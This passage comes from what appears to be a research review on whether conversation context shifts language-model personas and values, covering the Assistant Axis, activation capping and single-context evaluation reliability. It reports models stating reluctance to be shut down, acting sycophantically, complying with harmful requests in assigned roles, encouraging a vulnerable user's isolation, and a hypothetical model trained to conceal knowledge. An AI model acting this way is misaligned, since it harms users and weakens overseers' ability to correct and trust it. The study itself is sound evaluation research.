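Radmard (2025) measured how much more probable a set of well-behaved answers was than a set of harmful ones in Mistral Small 24B. A history of answers from the badly behaved persona moved the model towards the harmful answers in all the areas tested. Bad advice in one area usually affected the others as well, so the answers conveyed more about the speaker's general character than about medicine or sport. This is joint movement again, in an experiment with a proper control. Neither conversation length nor a tendency to please the user can explain the shift,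 because the user asks the same absurd questions in every version.

The model could still be copying if the badly behaved persona's typical answers were mostly yes. The context would then be a long run of agreement, which might itself make the model more compliant. Random answers control for this only if the real lists contain similar numbers of yes and no answers.

The results were also less regular in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. Only the lists that came from medical advice reliably affected every area, and every list had barely any effect on answers to finance questions.

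In one variation, the researchers removed the persona prompt before collecting the yes/no answers but left the bad advice in the conversation. This reversed the effect for Mistral, so the bad advice now made harmful answers less likely. Radmard suggests that the model adopted a "defensive" persona in response to dangerous advice it couldn't explain. This may be right. But if a shift towards harm means that the model has copied a bad persona, and a shift away from harm means that it has adopted a cautious one, the explanation fits both outcomes and neither result tests it.

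The experiment's design makes it weak evidence about everyday use, because the researchers chose the most revealing questions and measured small changes in probability rather than the advice a user would receive. It does show that two models can pick up a character from very slight cues, and ordinary conversation contains much stronger ones.

### A character's voice without its values

A model can also sound like someone else while its decisions stay the same, as the register explanation predicts. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how a model sounds separately from what it decides. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B the characters of Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie, either through a short system prompt or through biographical examples in the context. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Voldemort and Stalin.

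Thirty test items produced two scores. Persona-adoption depth measures whether the model claims to be the character and keeps claiming this when asked to step out of the role. Value drift measures whether its behavior changes, mainly on harmful requests and moral questions.

GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort whichever method the researchers used. When they asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from examples refused to help, while the version with a two-sentence system prompt advised turning the public against the journalists. Most combinations of model, character and method scored high on adoption and low on drift. Spiral, a recurring style of speech that a short text can set off in GPT-4o, was an extreme case. It reached an adoption score of 0.81, refused all 40 harmful requests and scored 96 out of 100 on a set of alignment questions.

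So a change in a model's voice is poor evidence that its values have changed. If a model turns theatrical after a poem, we can't conclude that it would now act differently.

No combination showed the reverse, high value drift without the model also adopting the character. This is only weak support for the idea that values change through a persona, because every test began with an attempt to induce a character, so there was little chance of finding values that changed in some other way. The coding sessions may be an example of such a change, since they altered the tastes that models claimed but not their claim to be AI systems. *Personascope* would hardly register this, because five of the six components of value drift concern refusals and alignment. Marie Curie scored near zero on drift for the same reason, since playing her gives a model no cause to be harmful.

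Claude resisted the characters much more than Llama did. With a system prompt for Voldemort, Claude's adoption score was 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama. Under the formula, a model would behave this way if its training had left very little weight on anything but the assistant. Berczi and colleagues also suspect that Anthropic's character training is the reason.

The scores depend heavily on how the question is worded. One item tested whether Voldemort would invent an in-character reason for knowing modern facts. The rate was 0.94 with a leading question and 0.55 with an open one. The published scores use the open versions, but most combinations had few samples, and GPT-4.1 judged all the answers, including its own.

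### Where the explanations overlap

Some of these rival explanations may describe the same process at different levels. Shanahan and colleagues attribute role play to a model's ability to continue in the same vein after a few examples, and copying is the same ability. A run of obedient replies could be evidence of an obedient character or just a pattern to continue, and both explanations predict another obedient reply. A model that flatters its user could be departing from its persona or playing a flatterer. A model that plays Voldemort but refuses to harm journalists could have changed only its register, or it could have taken on a separate persona, that of an assistant who is acting.

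A single changed answer can't distinguish between these two explanations, even in principle. In the shutdown example, acceptance fell from 0.87 to 0.69 because the dramatic persona gained weight, which is a change of character. Acceptance would have fallen by the same amount if the weights had stayed fixed and the reserved persona had changed its opinion, with its own acceptance dropping from 0.90 to 0.71.

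Collecting many answers in many contexts would help test whether personas explain the shifts. If there are only two personas, every context must move the answers along one fixed pattern, forwards or backwards. With three personas, every shift is a mixture of two patterns. If a few patterns found in half of the contexts predicted the shifts in the other half, that would be hard to explain by new information or copied wording. A general tendency to agree would also produce such a pattern, so the questions would have to include reversed statements. Allowing more personas weakens the test, and with enough of them any set of answers fits.

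Marks and colleagues imagine a developer training a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice, who knows what happened and lies about it. Or, whenever the subject comes up, it might switch to playing Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who is telling the truth. The replies could be identical, so a questionnaire could not distinguish Alice from Bob without some measurement of the model's internal activity.

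## Do measurements inside the model support the persona explanation?

Telling Alice from Bob requires measuring what a model computes before it answers. Researchers can do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models process text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If the persona explanation is right, some pattern in the activations should differ between characters. Ordinary conversation should then change that pattern, and changing it artificially should change the model's answers.

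### How the Assistant Axis works

Lu and colleagues looked for such a pattern in Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, ranging from editors and consultants to ghosts, and used five system prompts for each. With each prompt, the models answered the same 240 questions, such as how they viewed people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. The researchers also collected 1,200 answers to the same questions from the default persona.

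Another language model judged whether each answer expressed the role, and the researchers discarded the answers that didn't. For each role, they then averaged the activations in a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers. This gave a single list of numbers for each role, called a role vector. Because every role answered the same questions, differences between the vectors should mostly reflect the roles rather than the topics of the questions.

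The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the next most important direction, and so on. The first component had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles had similar positions along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The researchers found this component without using the default persona, and when they added it afterwards, it was almost at the consultants' end.

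This result suggested a simpler measure. The Assistant Axis is the default persona's average activation minus the average of the role vectors:

v = d − (1/K) Σ rₖ

Here d is the average activation of the default persona, rₖ is the vector for role k, and K is the number of role vectors. Only answers that fully adopted a role count towards these vectors. The position of a new reply is the projection ⟨a, v⟩ of its average activation a onto the axis. A high value means the reply resembles those of the default persona, and a low value means it resembles role play.

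Lu and colleagues tested whether this direction affects behavior or is only a by-product of how different characters write. They added or subtracted a multiple of v while the models were answering, a technique known as steering. They used 50 professional roles that models normally play while still admitting to being an AI. Steering along the direction influenced who the models claimed to be. For example, when Qwen was playing a debugger and was asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model, but after steering away from the default, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma respond in mystical, poetic prose.

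Part of the axis seems to come from pre-training. When the researchers steered two base models towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. This fits Marks and colleagues' account that post-training selects from characters the model has already learned.

### Which conversations move a model away from its default

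Lu and colleagues next measured positions on the axis during simulated conversations in four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each area, they wrote five user profiles with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. One profile was a graduate student who could not cope with even minor criticism from an advisor. Three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, took turns as the user. The tested models had no system prompt, so nobody had assigned them a character.

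Coding and writing conversations mostly stayed close to the default persona. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations ended much further away, in all three models and with all three simulated users. Gemma also moved somewhat in writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. Llama moved most when the subject was AI's inner life.

The stability of coding conversations seems to conflict with the changes that Ding and colleagues found in long coding sessions. But Llama 3.3 70B stayed near its default in both studies. For Qwen and Gemma, the coding conversations may have been too short, or the wrong kind, to cause a change. A model might also start to claim a favorite programming language without moving far along the axis.

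Some of these conversations were not very ordinary. The simulated user was told that its purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior", which is not why most people talk to a chatbot. In the philosophical conversations, users accused the model of hedging or demanded to know what the air tasted like to it. If the model goes along with such demands, the cause could be a tendency to please users. The therapy-like conversations are better evidence, because a user who describes their hands trembling in a pottery class isn't asking the model to take on a different persona.

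A model's position on the axis could also change for reasons other than a change in character. The axis contrasts default answers with role-played ones, and role-played answers tend to be more dramatic. A reply that comforts a grieving user uses different language from a checklist, even if the same assistant writes both. Some of the distance between coding and therapy conversations could therefore reflect differences in subject and register. The researchers controlled for subject when they built the axis by asking every role the same 240 questions, but they had no such control for the four kinds of conversation.

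### Slow drift or the latest message?

To find out what moves a model, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used each summary to predict the position of the model's next reply. The summaries accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

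These two figures are consistent, as an example shows. Suppose a message about grief always puts a model at position 2, and a message about code always puts it at 8. The latest message then predicts the position exactly, but it predicts the change poorly because the change also depends on the previous message. After a message about grief, the change is −6 if the previous message was about code and 0 if it was also about grief.

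If every message about grief instead moved the model one step down from its current position, the message would predict the change perfectly, but the position would depend on how many such messages had come before. Slow drift, with each message adding a little to the last, would produce this pattern, but the researchers found the opposite.

The evidence is not conclusive, because a message also indicates what kind of conversation it belongs to. If ten turns about distress had gradually moved a model away from its default, a regression could still predict the model's low position from the eleventh message, because that message would also be about distress. A better test would be to send the eleventh message in a new chat and compare the model's positions in the two chats.

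Other details, however, favor an immediate response. Lu and colleagues found similar results when they also measured the conversations with the first principal component. On this measure, some therapy-like and philosophical conversations began far from the default, while some writing conversations began away from it and moved back. In another case, a prompt assigned Qwen a criminal character. When the user later asked for ordinary explanations and practical advice, Qwen's position returned to the default range, and Qwen then refused the next harmful request in about half of the attempts.

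Anthropic says in its summary of the study that therapy-like and philosophical conversations made models "steadily drift" away from their default. That describes the average curves well enough but is misleading about the cause. A model can move further each turn because the user's messages become more intense, and the user may write more intense messages because of the model's replies. The averages after many turns also include only the conversations that lasted that long. If a user changed the subject, the model might return to its default much faster than "drift" implies.

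### Does distance from the default lead to harmful answers?

Lu and colleagues tested this by assigning the model each of the 275 roles and asking it ten unrelated questions in each role, which produced 2,750 opening exchanges at different positions on the axis. They followed each exchange with 440 different requests for harmful help and counted how often the model complied.

Models that started further from the default assistant persona complied with harmful requests more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in harmful answers that position accounted for, about 15% to 27%. Much of the rest depended on which role the model was playing. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the default persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model has moved from the assistant persona, but not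 which character it has moved towards.

The researchers measured position before the harmful request, so the harmful answer could not have caused the low position. But because every position came from an assigned role, we can't use the correlation to estimate how often a model becomes harmful after drifting the same distance in a conversation about grief. A model that offers warm comfort could be far from the default and still refuse every dangerous request.

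### What activation capping adds

If a low position causes harmful answers, preventing it should reduce them. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which changes a layer's activations only when their projection onto the axis falls below a threshold:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations for one token, v is the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ is the threshold. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection of h onto v is 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If the projection is 3, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v to h and raises the projection to 5. The part of h perpendicular to the axis doesn't change.

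The researchers capped activations at every token in a block of adjacent layers, eight of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of a large sample of projections, which is close to the average for default answers. A threshold near the average probably alters many normal activations slightly, even though the cap is meant to act only on abnormal activity.

Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that assign a harmful character and then ask a question suited to it. It did not lower overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary puts the reduction lower, at "roughly 50%". Without capping, the prompts drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so even a 60% reduction leaves many harmful answers. The researchers also chose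 the layers and threshold that worked best on these tests, which may make the result look slightly better than it would on new prompts.

The evidence from more natural conversations is limited to case studies. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious. Qwen was cautious at first but later encouraged the belief, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. In another, a distressed user grew attached to Llama, which eventually failed to recognize a mental health emergency and encouraged the user's wish to withdraw from the world. The researchers reran both conversations with capping on, using the same user messages. Qwen's replies became more measured, and Llama recognized the distress and suggested contact with other people.

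These replays are better evidence of causation than the position curves, because only the activations differed. However, a few selected conversations can't show how often capping would help ordinary users. They also don't establish that a change of character caused the bad replies, because the assistant end of the axis seems to include caution and harmlessness, and strengthening those traits could improve a bad reply whatever its cause.

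### The same internal switch in role play and ordinary chat

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) provide more specific evidence in *Many Are My Names*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into many features, each of which often corresponds to a recognizable idea or style. They recorded these features in Gemma 3 4B while it answered emotional messages as the default assistant or as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog. The model also wrote stories about emotional characters.

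One feature was active in all the stories and in at least 97.5% of replies by the janitor, the robot and the dog, but in only 4.3% of the default assistant's replies. It was active more often when users expressed strong emotions, appearing in 23% of replies to stress and 16.2% of replies to anger. Some of these replies had a theatrical tone or included stage directions, though users hadn't asked for role play. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the replies returned to the assistant's usual manner.

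This is close to what the persona explanation predicts, since an emotional message activated a feature that is normally active when the model has been assigned a character. But the feature may track dramatic style more than character. Strengthening it added literary flair and poetic devices, and it was active in only 45% of the English teacher's replies. The teacher was as much an assigned persona as the dog but wrote more like an assistant.

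Gemma entered this mode immediately after an emotional message, while Llama 3.1 8B moved into it over several turns. So at least one small model seems to drift gradually, whatever explains the regression results in the larger models.

Danilov and colleagues also found that the four assigned personas kept many features of the assistant. One that makes the model comfort the user was active in more than 99% of replies by every persona. That could be because the users were upset, but a feature linked to being an AI was also active in 47% to 98.9% of the personas' replies. In the stories, apart from that AI feature, features for the assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of samples. An assigned persona therefore looks more like the assistant with something added than like a separate speaker. If so, a calculation that assigns probabilities to distinct personas is useful for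 predictions but oversimplifies the model.

### Do models believe what they say in a role?

A model playing Charles Darwin may say that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether the model also represents that claim as true. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish 800 true statements from 800 false ones using the model's activations. The classifier's scores are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

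The main experiment used Llama 3.3 70B and 15 personas: ten historical figures and five typical people of a period. For each persona, the researchers wrote 120 claims that are false today but that the person would have believed. They compared these with false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected, to separate the persona's influence from a general tendency to treat false statements as true.

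The researchers created the personas in several ways, including a system prompt, a list of biographical facts, and further training. With a system prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time. To test each belief, they wrote the claim as the model's own answer, then told it that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure. They also checked whether the model used the claim in later reasoning.

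The table shows results for three kinds of further training. The third, emergent misalignment, is a broad harmful change that can follow training on narrow bad examples, such as poor medical advice. Its classifier score is for false claims about historical atrocities, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

| Training | Change in classifier score | Claim defended | Claim used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
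| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on in-character answers, the model spoke fluently as the historical person, but its internal classification of the person's false beliefs hardly changed. It defended only 14.2% of those beliefs, compared with 64.9% of claims that were true both then and now. It often took back a false claim while staying in character. Models with only a system prompt or biographical facts defended the false beliefs even less often.

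Role play lowered the classifier's scores for false claims in general, but less for those the character would have believed. This difference appeared in all 15 personas with a system prompt. It also appeared when the context contained 32 biographical facts and no name, but not when the facts were neutral or came from a mix of people. So a persona affects how the model represents a claim, though usually not enough to make a false claim look true.

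The biographical facts are the closest of these methods to an ordinary context because they never explicitly assign a role. But they were chosen to suggest one person, and a typical conversation gives much weaker clues. If strong clues hardly change what a model represents as true, a poem or a chat about chess probably won't change it much either.

This internal measurement does not settle whether Alice or Bob is speaking, even though it seems to make the role-played Darwin an Alice, who knows the modern answer and conceals it. A novelist who knows the facts can still write an honest character who is mistaken, and the classifier measures something about the model as a whole rather than what the character is supposed to know.

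The classifier may also partly measure how plausible or familiar a statement sounds. Its scores predicted which false beliefs a model would defend, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.21. The result concerns facts about the world, and a statement such as "I like order" has no comparable truth value for a language model. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore can't tell whether a persona changes only the stated attitude or an underlying preference too.

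### The missing link to questionnaire answers

To test the persona explanation properly, researchers would need to record a model's position on the axis and its questionnaire answers after the same conversations. If the explanation is right, contexts that move the model further should usually change its answers more, and capping should reverse at least part of the change. None of these studies ran this test. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) combines a 60-item Big Five questionnaire with internal measurements, but it concerns psychological traits, not distance from the default persona.

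In the closest test, *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) further trained copies of Qwen 3 32B on invented articles and reports about why people use AI. One copy was trained on claims that users mostly want to exploit others, and another on claims that they mostly want to help. The first copy became less trusting on questionnaires and sent less money to strangers in a trust game. All the trained copies also moved away from the default end of the Assistant Axis, and the first copy moved furthest.

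The movement along the axis accompanied the models' new beliefs about users but did not cause them. Capping that movement left the models' stated beliefs the same and hardly changed the amounts of money. A study that measured both changes without capping the movement could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the persona shift changed the models' attitudes.

The persona explanation could still hold for ordinary conversation despite this result. Kumar and colleagues had trained the models to accept particular claims about users, and a model can repeat learned claims whatever its persona. They also report how capping affected those claims and the trust game, but not how it affected the broader personality questionnaires. The experiment does show why a model's position on the axis can't substitute for its stated attitudes.

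The evidence is also limited because simulated users wrote nearly all the conversations in these studies. The Assistant Axis study tested three models without extended reasoning, and all three are older than today's leading systems. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurements on closed models such as Claude or GPT, so their developers would have to do so and publish the results.

### A verdict on the persona explanation

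Measurements inside the model support the persona explanation. Models have an internal direction that distinguishes the default assistant from other characters. Shifting a model's activations along this direction changes who the model claims to be, and emotional conversations can also shift them without any instruction to play a role. The explanation is strongest for unusual replies in such conversations, where capping activations along the direction also changed the outcome.

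The evidence for the persona explanation is much weaker for the small questionnaire shifts that follow a poem, an encyclopedia paragraph or a chat about grammar. None of these studies traced such a shift from the context, through an internal change of persona, to the answer. Kumar and colleagues also showed that attitudes can change while the axis plays little causal part. Persona is a reasonable hypothesis for these small shifts, but so are copying, sycophancy and the effects of question format. A changed score alone does not show that a different character has answered.

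## What can a test in a single context show?

In a single-context evaluation, researchers ask every question in the same setting, usually a short prompt with no earlier conversation. The question set that Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2022 is an early and influential example. They tested models that varied in size and in the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback they had received. Larger models, and those with more of this training, tended to express several worrying attitudes more often, including reluctance to be shut down. Those models are long out of date, but the argument over what the results meant applies to any single-context evaluation.

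### Whose attitudes did the questions measure?

Perez and colleagues gave even their base models a prompt that labelled the speakers "Human" and "Assistant". One critic argued that the results therefore described the Assistant, a character the model was simulating, rather than the model as a whole. With the right prompt, the same model might play a very similar character that doesn't object to being switched off. The critic cared most about whether bad behavior appeared in nearly all the characters people might want a model to play.

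Perez replied that the prompt was very plain and did not specify whether the assistant was helpful, harmless or honest, so the model's answers should average over the assistants it could be simulating. He interpreted the score as the fraction of those assistants that show a behavior, and he found it concerning that such a prompt produced bad behavior by default. He accepted that other plain prompts might give different results.

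The critic was right that the results don't extend to every character. That matters less for a chatbot than for a base model, because the assistant is the character most users meet. The critic also pointed out that almost any large model will write a story about a dangerous robot if asked. This helps Perez's case, because he didn't ask for a dangerous robot and some models expressed the attitudes anyway.

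But the data can't establish "the fraction of assistants." If 30% of a model's answers oppose shutdown, that could mean that 30% of the possible assistants always oppose it, or that every assistant opposes it 30% of the time. The prompt also determines how much weight each possible assistant gets, so another plain prompt could give a different average.

The comparison between models has a similar weakness. Every model received the same prompt, but a larger model may have inferred a different character from it. For example, models with more training were more likely to say, correctly, that they could solve complex text tasks, but also more likely to say, wrongly, that they had internet access. A model playing a very capable AI would make both claims.

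### Three claims that need different evidence

The statement that a model "resists shutdown" could mean that it sometimes resists, that it resists at a certain rate when people use it, or that it has a stable disposition to resist.

A test in a single context can show that a behavior is possible. If a model responds to a plain prompt by saying it doesn't want to be unplugged, it can say so without a jailbreak or an assigned persona. A negative result is much less informative, because another context might produce the behavior.

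A test in a single context measures how often a behavior occurs in that context only. Estimating how often it occurs in real use requires testing in contexts that resemble those of real users. The two rates would be the same if context made no difference, but testing in one context can't show whether it does.

To say that a model has a disposition is to make a claim about how it would respond in contexts that nobody has tested, and usually about what it would do as well as what it would say. Even an accurate measure of how often a model gives a response doesn't establish a disposition. Suppose one model opposes shutdown in 30% of its answers whatever the context, while another always opposes it in 30% of contexts and never in the rest. Their rates in use are the same, but the first has a weak general tendency and the second reacts strongly to particular contexts. An evaluator who tested the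 second model in only one context would report a rate of either 0% or 100%.

### Why evaluators still use one context

Testing in a single context takes less compute than testing in many. Adding sixteen context prefixes to a test of 1,000 questions, and keeping the version without a prefix, turns it into 17,000 questions. Other laboratories can also easily repeat a test that uses a fixed prompt. If a developer's new model opposes shutdown twice as often as the old one under the same prompt, its behavior has changed, even if we don't know how often it opposes shutdown in actual use.

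Some measurements barely change with the wording of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that average accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four versions of the prompt. In a set of safety ratings, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, compared with 43.8% for the choice of judge models. However, these tests did not vary the conversation before the task.

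Stated preferences appear to be much less stable. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) used five question formats to ask models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, loss of memory and human oversight. In one format, the model chose between two outcomes. In another, Hung offered it points and measured the level of an unwanted outcome at which it stopped taking them. The main analysis covered five models because three others, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers.

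Hung divided the variation in the scores into parts. The differences between models that stayed the same across formats had a variance of 0.028. The differences that changed with the format had a variance of 0.196, and random variation between repeated answers had a variance of 0.328. The reliability of a single measurement in one format is the stable part divided by the total of all three:

0.028 / (0.028 + 0.196 + 0.328) ≈ 0.05

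With a reliability of 1, the differences between models would be exactly the same in another format. Excluding random variation, 87.6% of the differences between models changed with the format. The method overestimates this share somewhat. In 200 simulations with no format effect, it gave 27.8% on average, but never more than 44.2%.

Even with five formats and five repetitions, reliability was only 0.305 for shutdown, compared with 0.894 for human oversight. A single-format test could therefore be much more informative about one attitude than about another. The study is a single-author paper from a short research event. It varied the question format rather than the earlier conversation, so it is only indirect evidence of how much ordinary context matters.

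Testing models under the same conditions shows which scores higher in those conditions. The order could change in others, since the same stories moved the deontology scores of two of OpenAI's davinci models in opposite directions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how well the differences between five models' safety scores would hold up under a different benchmark or scaffold, the software that surrounds a model. The reliability was 0.251, but the confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.879, so five models were too few to settle the question.

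### What the margin of error leaves out

Messing writes each score as an average plus the effects of everything that varied in the test. For questions asked in different conversations, a simple version is:

Y = μ + qᵢ + cⱼ + (qc)ᵢⱼ + e

Here Y is the score for one answer, 1 if it shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't, and μ is the average over all questions and contexts. qᵢ is the effect of question i, and cⱼ is the effect of context j. (qc)ᵢⱼ is the additional effect of context j on answers to question i. For example, a fearful poem might change answers about shutdown but not about tidiness. Finally, e is the random variation between repeated answers to the same question in the same context.

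In a single-context test, the context effect cⱼ is the same for every answer. Asking more questions averages out the other effects but not cⱼ, and the results don't show how large it is.

Suppose a model shows reluctance to be shut down in 30% of its answers to 1,000 different questions. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or 2.8 percentage points. This calculation treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy over all similar questions. Generalizing to new questions requires a wider margin, and so does generalizing to new contexts.

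Now suppose that the model's rate varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that the evaluator picks contexts at random from real use. If J is the number of contexts and N is the number of questions, each asked once, the margin in percentage points is approximately:

1.96 × √(8² / J + 45.8² / N)

When the rate is 30%, a single answer has a standard deviation of 45.8 percentage points. The table shows the margin for the rate across all contexts.

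| Contexts | Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | ±15.9 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | ±15.7 points |
| 16 | 1,000 | ±4.8 points |
| 16 | 100,000 | ±3.9 points |

Asking a hundred times as many questions in one context barely reduces the margin. Splitting the original 1,000 questions across 16 contexts reduces it to about 5 points. In practice, the evaluator would have to estimate the 8-point standard deviation from those 16 contexts, which would widen the margin to a little over 5 points. The standard deviation can't be estimated from a single context.

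In Messing's simulations, confidence intervals that left out variation from prompts and judges contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew. The intervals became narrower, but the error they left out stayed the same size.

The invented example also makes most real tests look more reliable than they are, because an empty context is not a random sample of everyday use. If a model is usually more cautious in a new chat than partway through a conversation, the test will underestimate the problem, and the margin of error doesn't account for this bias.

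### Behavior that few contexts trigger

An accurate average can still hide a serious problem. Suppose a model always gives a harmful answer in 1% of contexts and never does in the other 99%. Its overall rate of harmful answers is then 1%, smaller than any of the margins in the table. But at a million conversations a day, the model would give 10,000 harmful answers daily.

If 1% of contexts trigger a behavior, the chance that n random contexts all miss it is 0.99ⁿ. With 16 contexts, that chance is 85%. An evaluator needs 299 contexts to bring it down to 5%, and so have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. If the triggering contexts produce the behavior only half the time, and the evaluator asks once in each context, the number rises to about 600.

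If 17% of contexts triggered harmful answers, 16 randomly chosen contexts would all miss them about 5% of the time. So an evaluator who sees no harmful answers in 16 random contexts can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 17% of contexts trigger them. Sixteen contexts may be plenty for estimating an average attitude but far too few for ruling out a rare harmful behavior.

### Do self-reports predict conduct?

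Even if a model stated the same attitude in every context, its behavior might not match. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-control, followed by tasks adapted from psychology. One was a card game that measured risk-taking. Another tested whether models would change their answers to moral dilemmas to agree with the user, by showing them the dilemmas again with a conflicting opinion from the user. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

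About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling the models to be agreeable strongly raised their agreeableness scores but had little consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user.

This is not enough to dismiss self-reports altogether. Broad personality traits predict specific actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The questionnaires and the tasks also took place in separate sessions, so the change of context could have hidden a connection between them.

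Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about specific behavior, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. They ran the task either in the same session as the questions or in a new one. The table shows the correlation between a model's answers and its behavior in the task, calculated within each model over about 54 combinations of settings and then averaged.

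| Task | Same session | Separate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same session, the average for the first three tasks was 0.40, which is within the range for people. Big Five scores reached no more than 0.07 on these tasks. In both kinds of session, when a model stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, its answers tended to be more stereotyped, so an evaluator who took the stated intention at face value would be wrong. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this pattern because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it.

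The sycophancy result shows how a test can create the consistency it measures. The models described themselves similarly in both kinds of session (a correlation of 0.59), but their behavior in one kind was unrelated to their behavior in the other. The questionnaire seems to have acted as a context prefix, so the models behaved more like their self-descriptions while those were still in the context. Users don't normally give a model a questionnaire before asking its opinion, so the result from separate sessions is the better guide to everyday use. Averaged over all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive correlation in separate sessions.

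Questionnaires written for humans might also ask about the wrong things. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits that chatbots actually have, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. He asked 25 models each question 30 times, always in a new conversation. He also collected the models' replies to realistic user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of those replies.

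A highly repeatable score can be a poor guide to a model's conduct. The models' scores were almost the same from run to run, with correlations of at least 0.965, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, although with 25 models even that could be due to chance. For caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded.

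Checking self-reports with another language model may not solve the problem. On a trait that resembled general helpfulness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by judge models but only at 0.18 with those by people. This difference comes from a single test with p = 0.04, so it needs replication.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used scenarios based directly on questionnaire statements, yet self-reports often failed to predict how 25 models ranked on a trait. In Geng and colleagues' tool-choice tests, words and actions could also shift by different amounts. It is therefore unsafe to infer a behavioral disposition from a questionnaire given in one context, or even in many.

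### Which shifts are faults?

Some differences in a model's behavior between contexts are desirable. According to Whole Trait Theory, people's behavior varies with the situation, and a model should respond to a grieving user differently than to a request for code review. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* applies a similar idea to self-reports. If people largely agree on the right action in a situation, a model may act against its usual disposition there even if its self-description is accurate.

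A reasonable test is whether the context gives the model a reason to change this particular answer, as new evidence in a document does for a factual claim. A paragraph about a sink gives it no reason to become more authoritarian.

By this test, even a changed answer about shutdown can be appropriate. In the debate over Perez's results, one commenter rewrote a shutdown question to say that the model was running slowly after crashes and its company wanted to overhaul it. The new version asked what the model would advise instead of how it felt. The probability that text-davinci-003 would advise following the plan was about 100%, although it still didn't say that it felt okay about the plan. These answers are compatible because someone can dislike a plan and still think it justified. A poem expressing fear gives the model no reason to change its advice, so it is a fault if the poem alone reverses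 that advice.

The size of the change also matters. A model might reasonably adjust its views after reading the arguments in a political book. But a model that adopted the views of whichever book it had just read would be unreliable, even though each book gave it some reason to change.

Other cases are hard to judge because we don't know which answer is correct. If a model denies having a favorite programming language in a new chat but names Python after a long coding session, at least one answer is misleading. Naming Python is false if the model has no preferences, while the denial is false if it has preferences that training taught it to deny. Making the two answers match would remove the variation between contexts, but both answers could then be wrong.

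## How can an evaluation take context into account?

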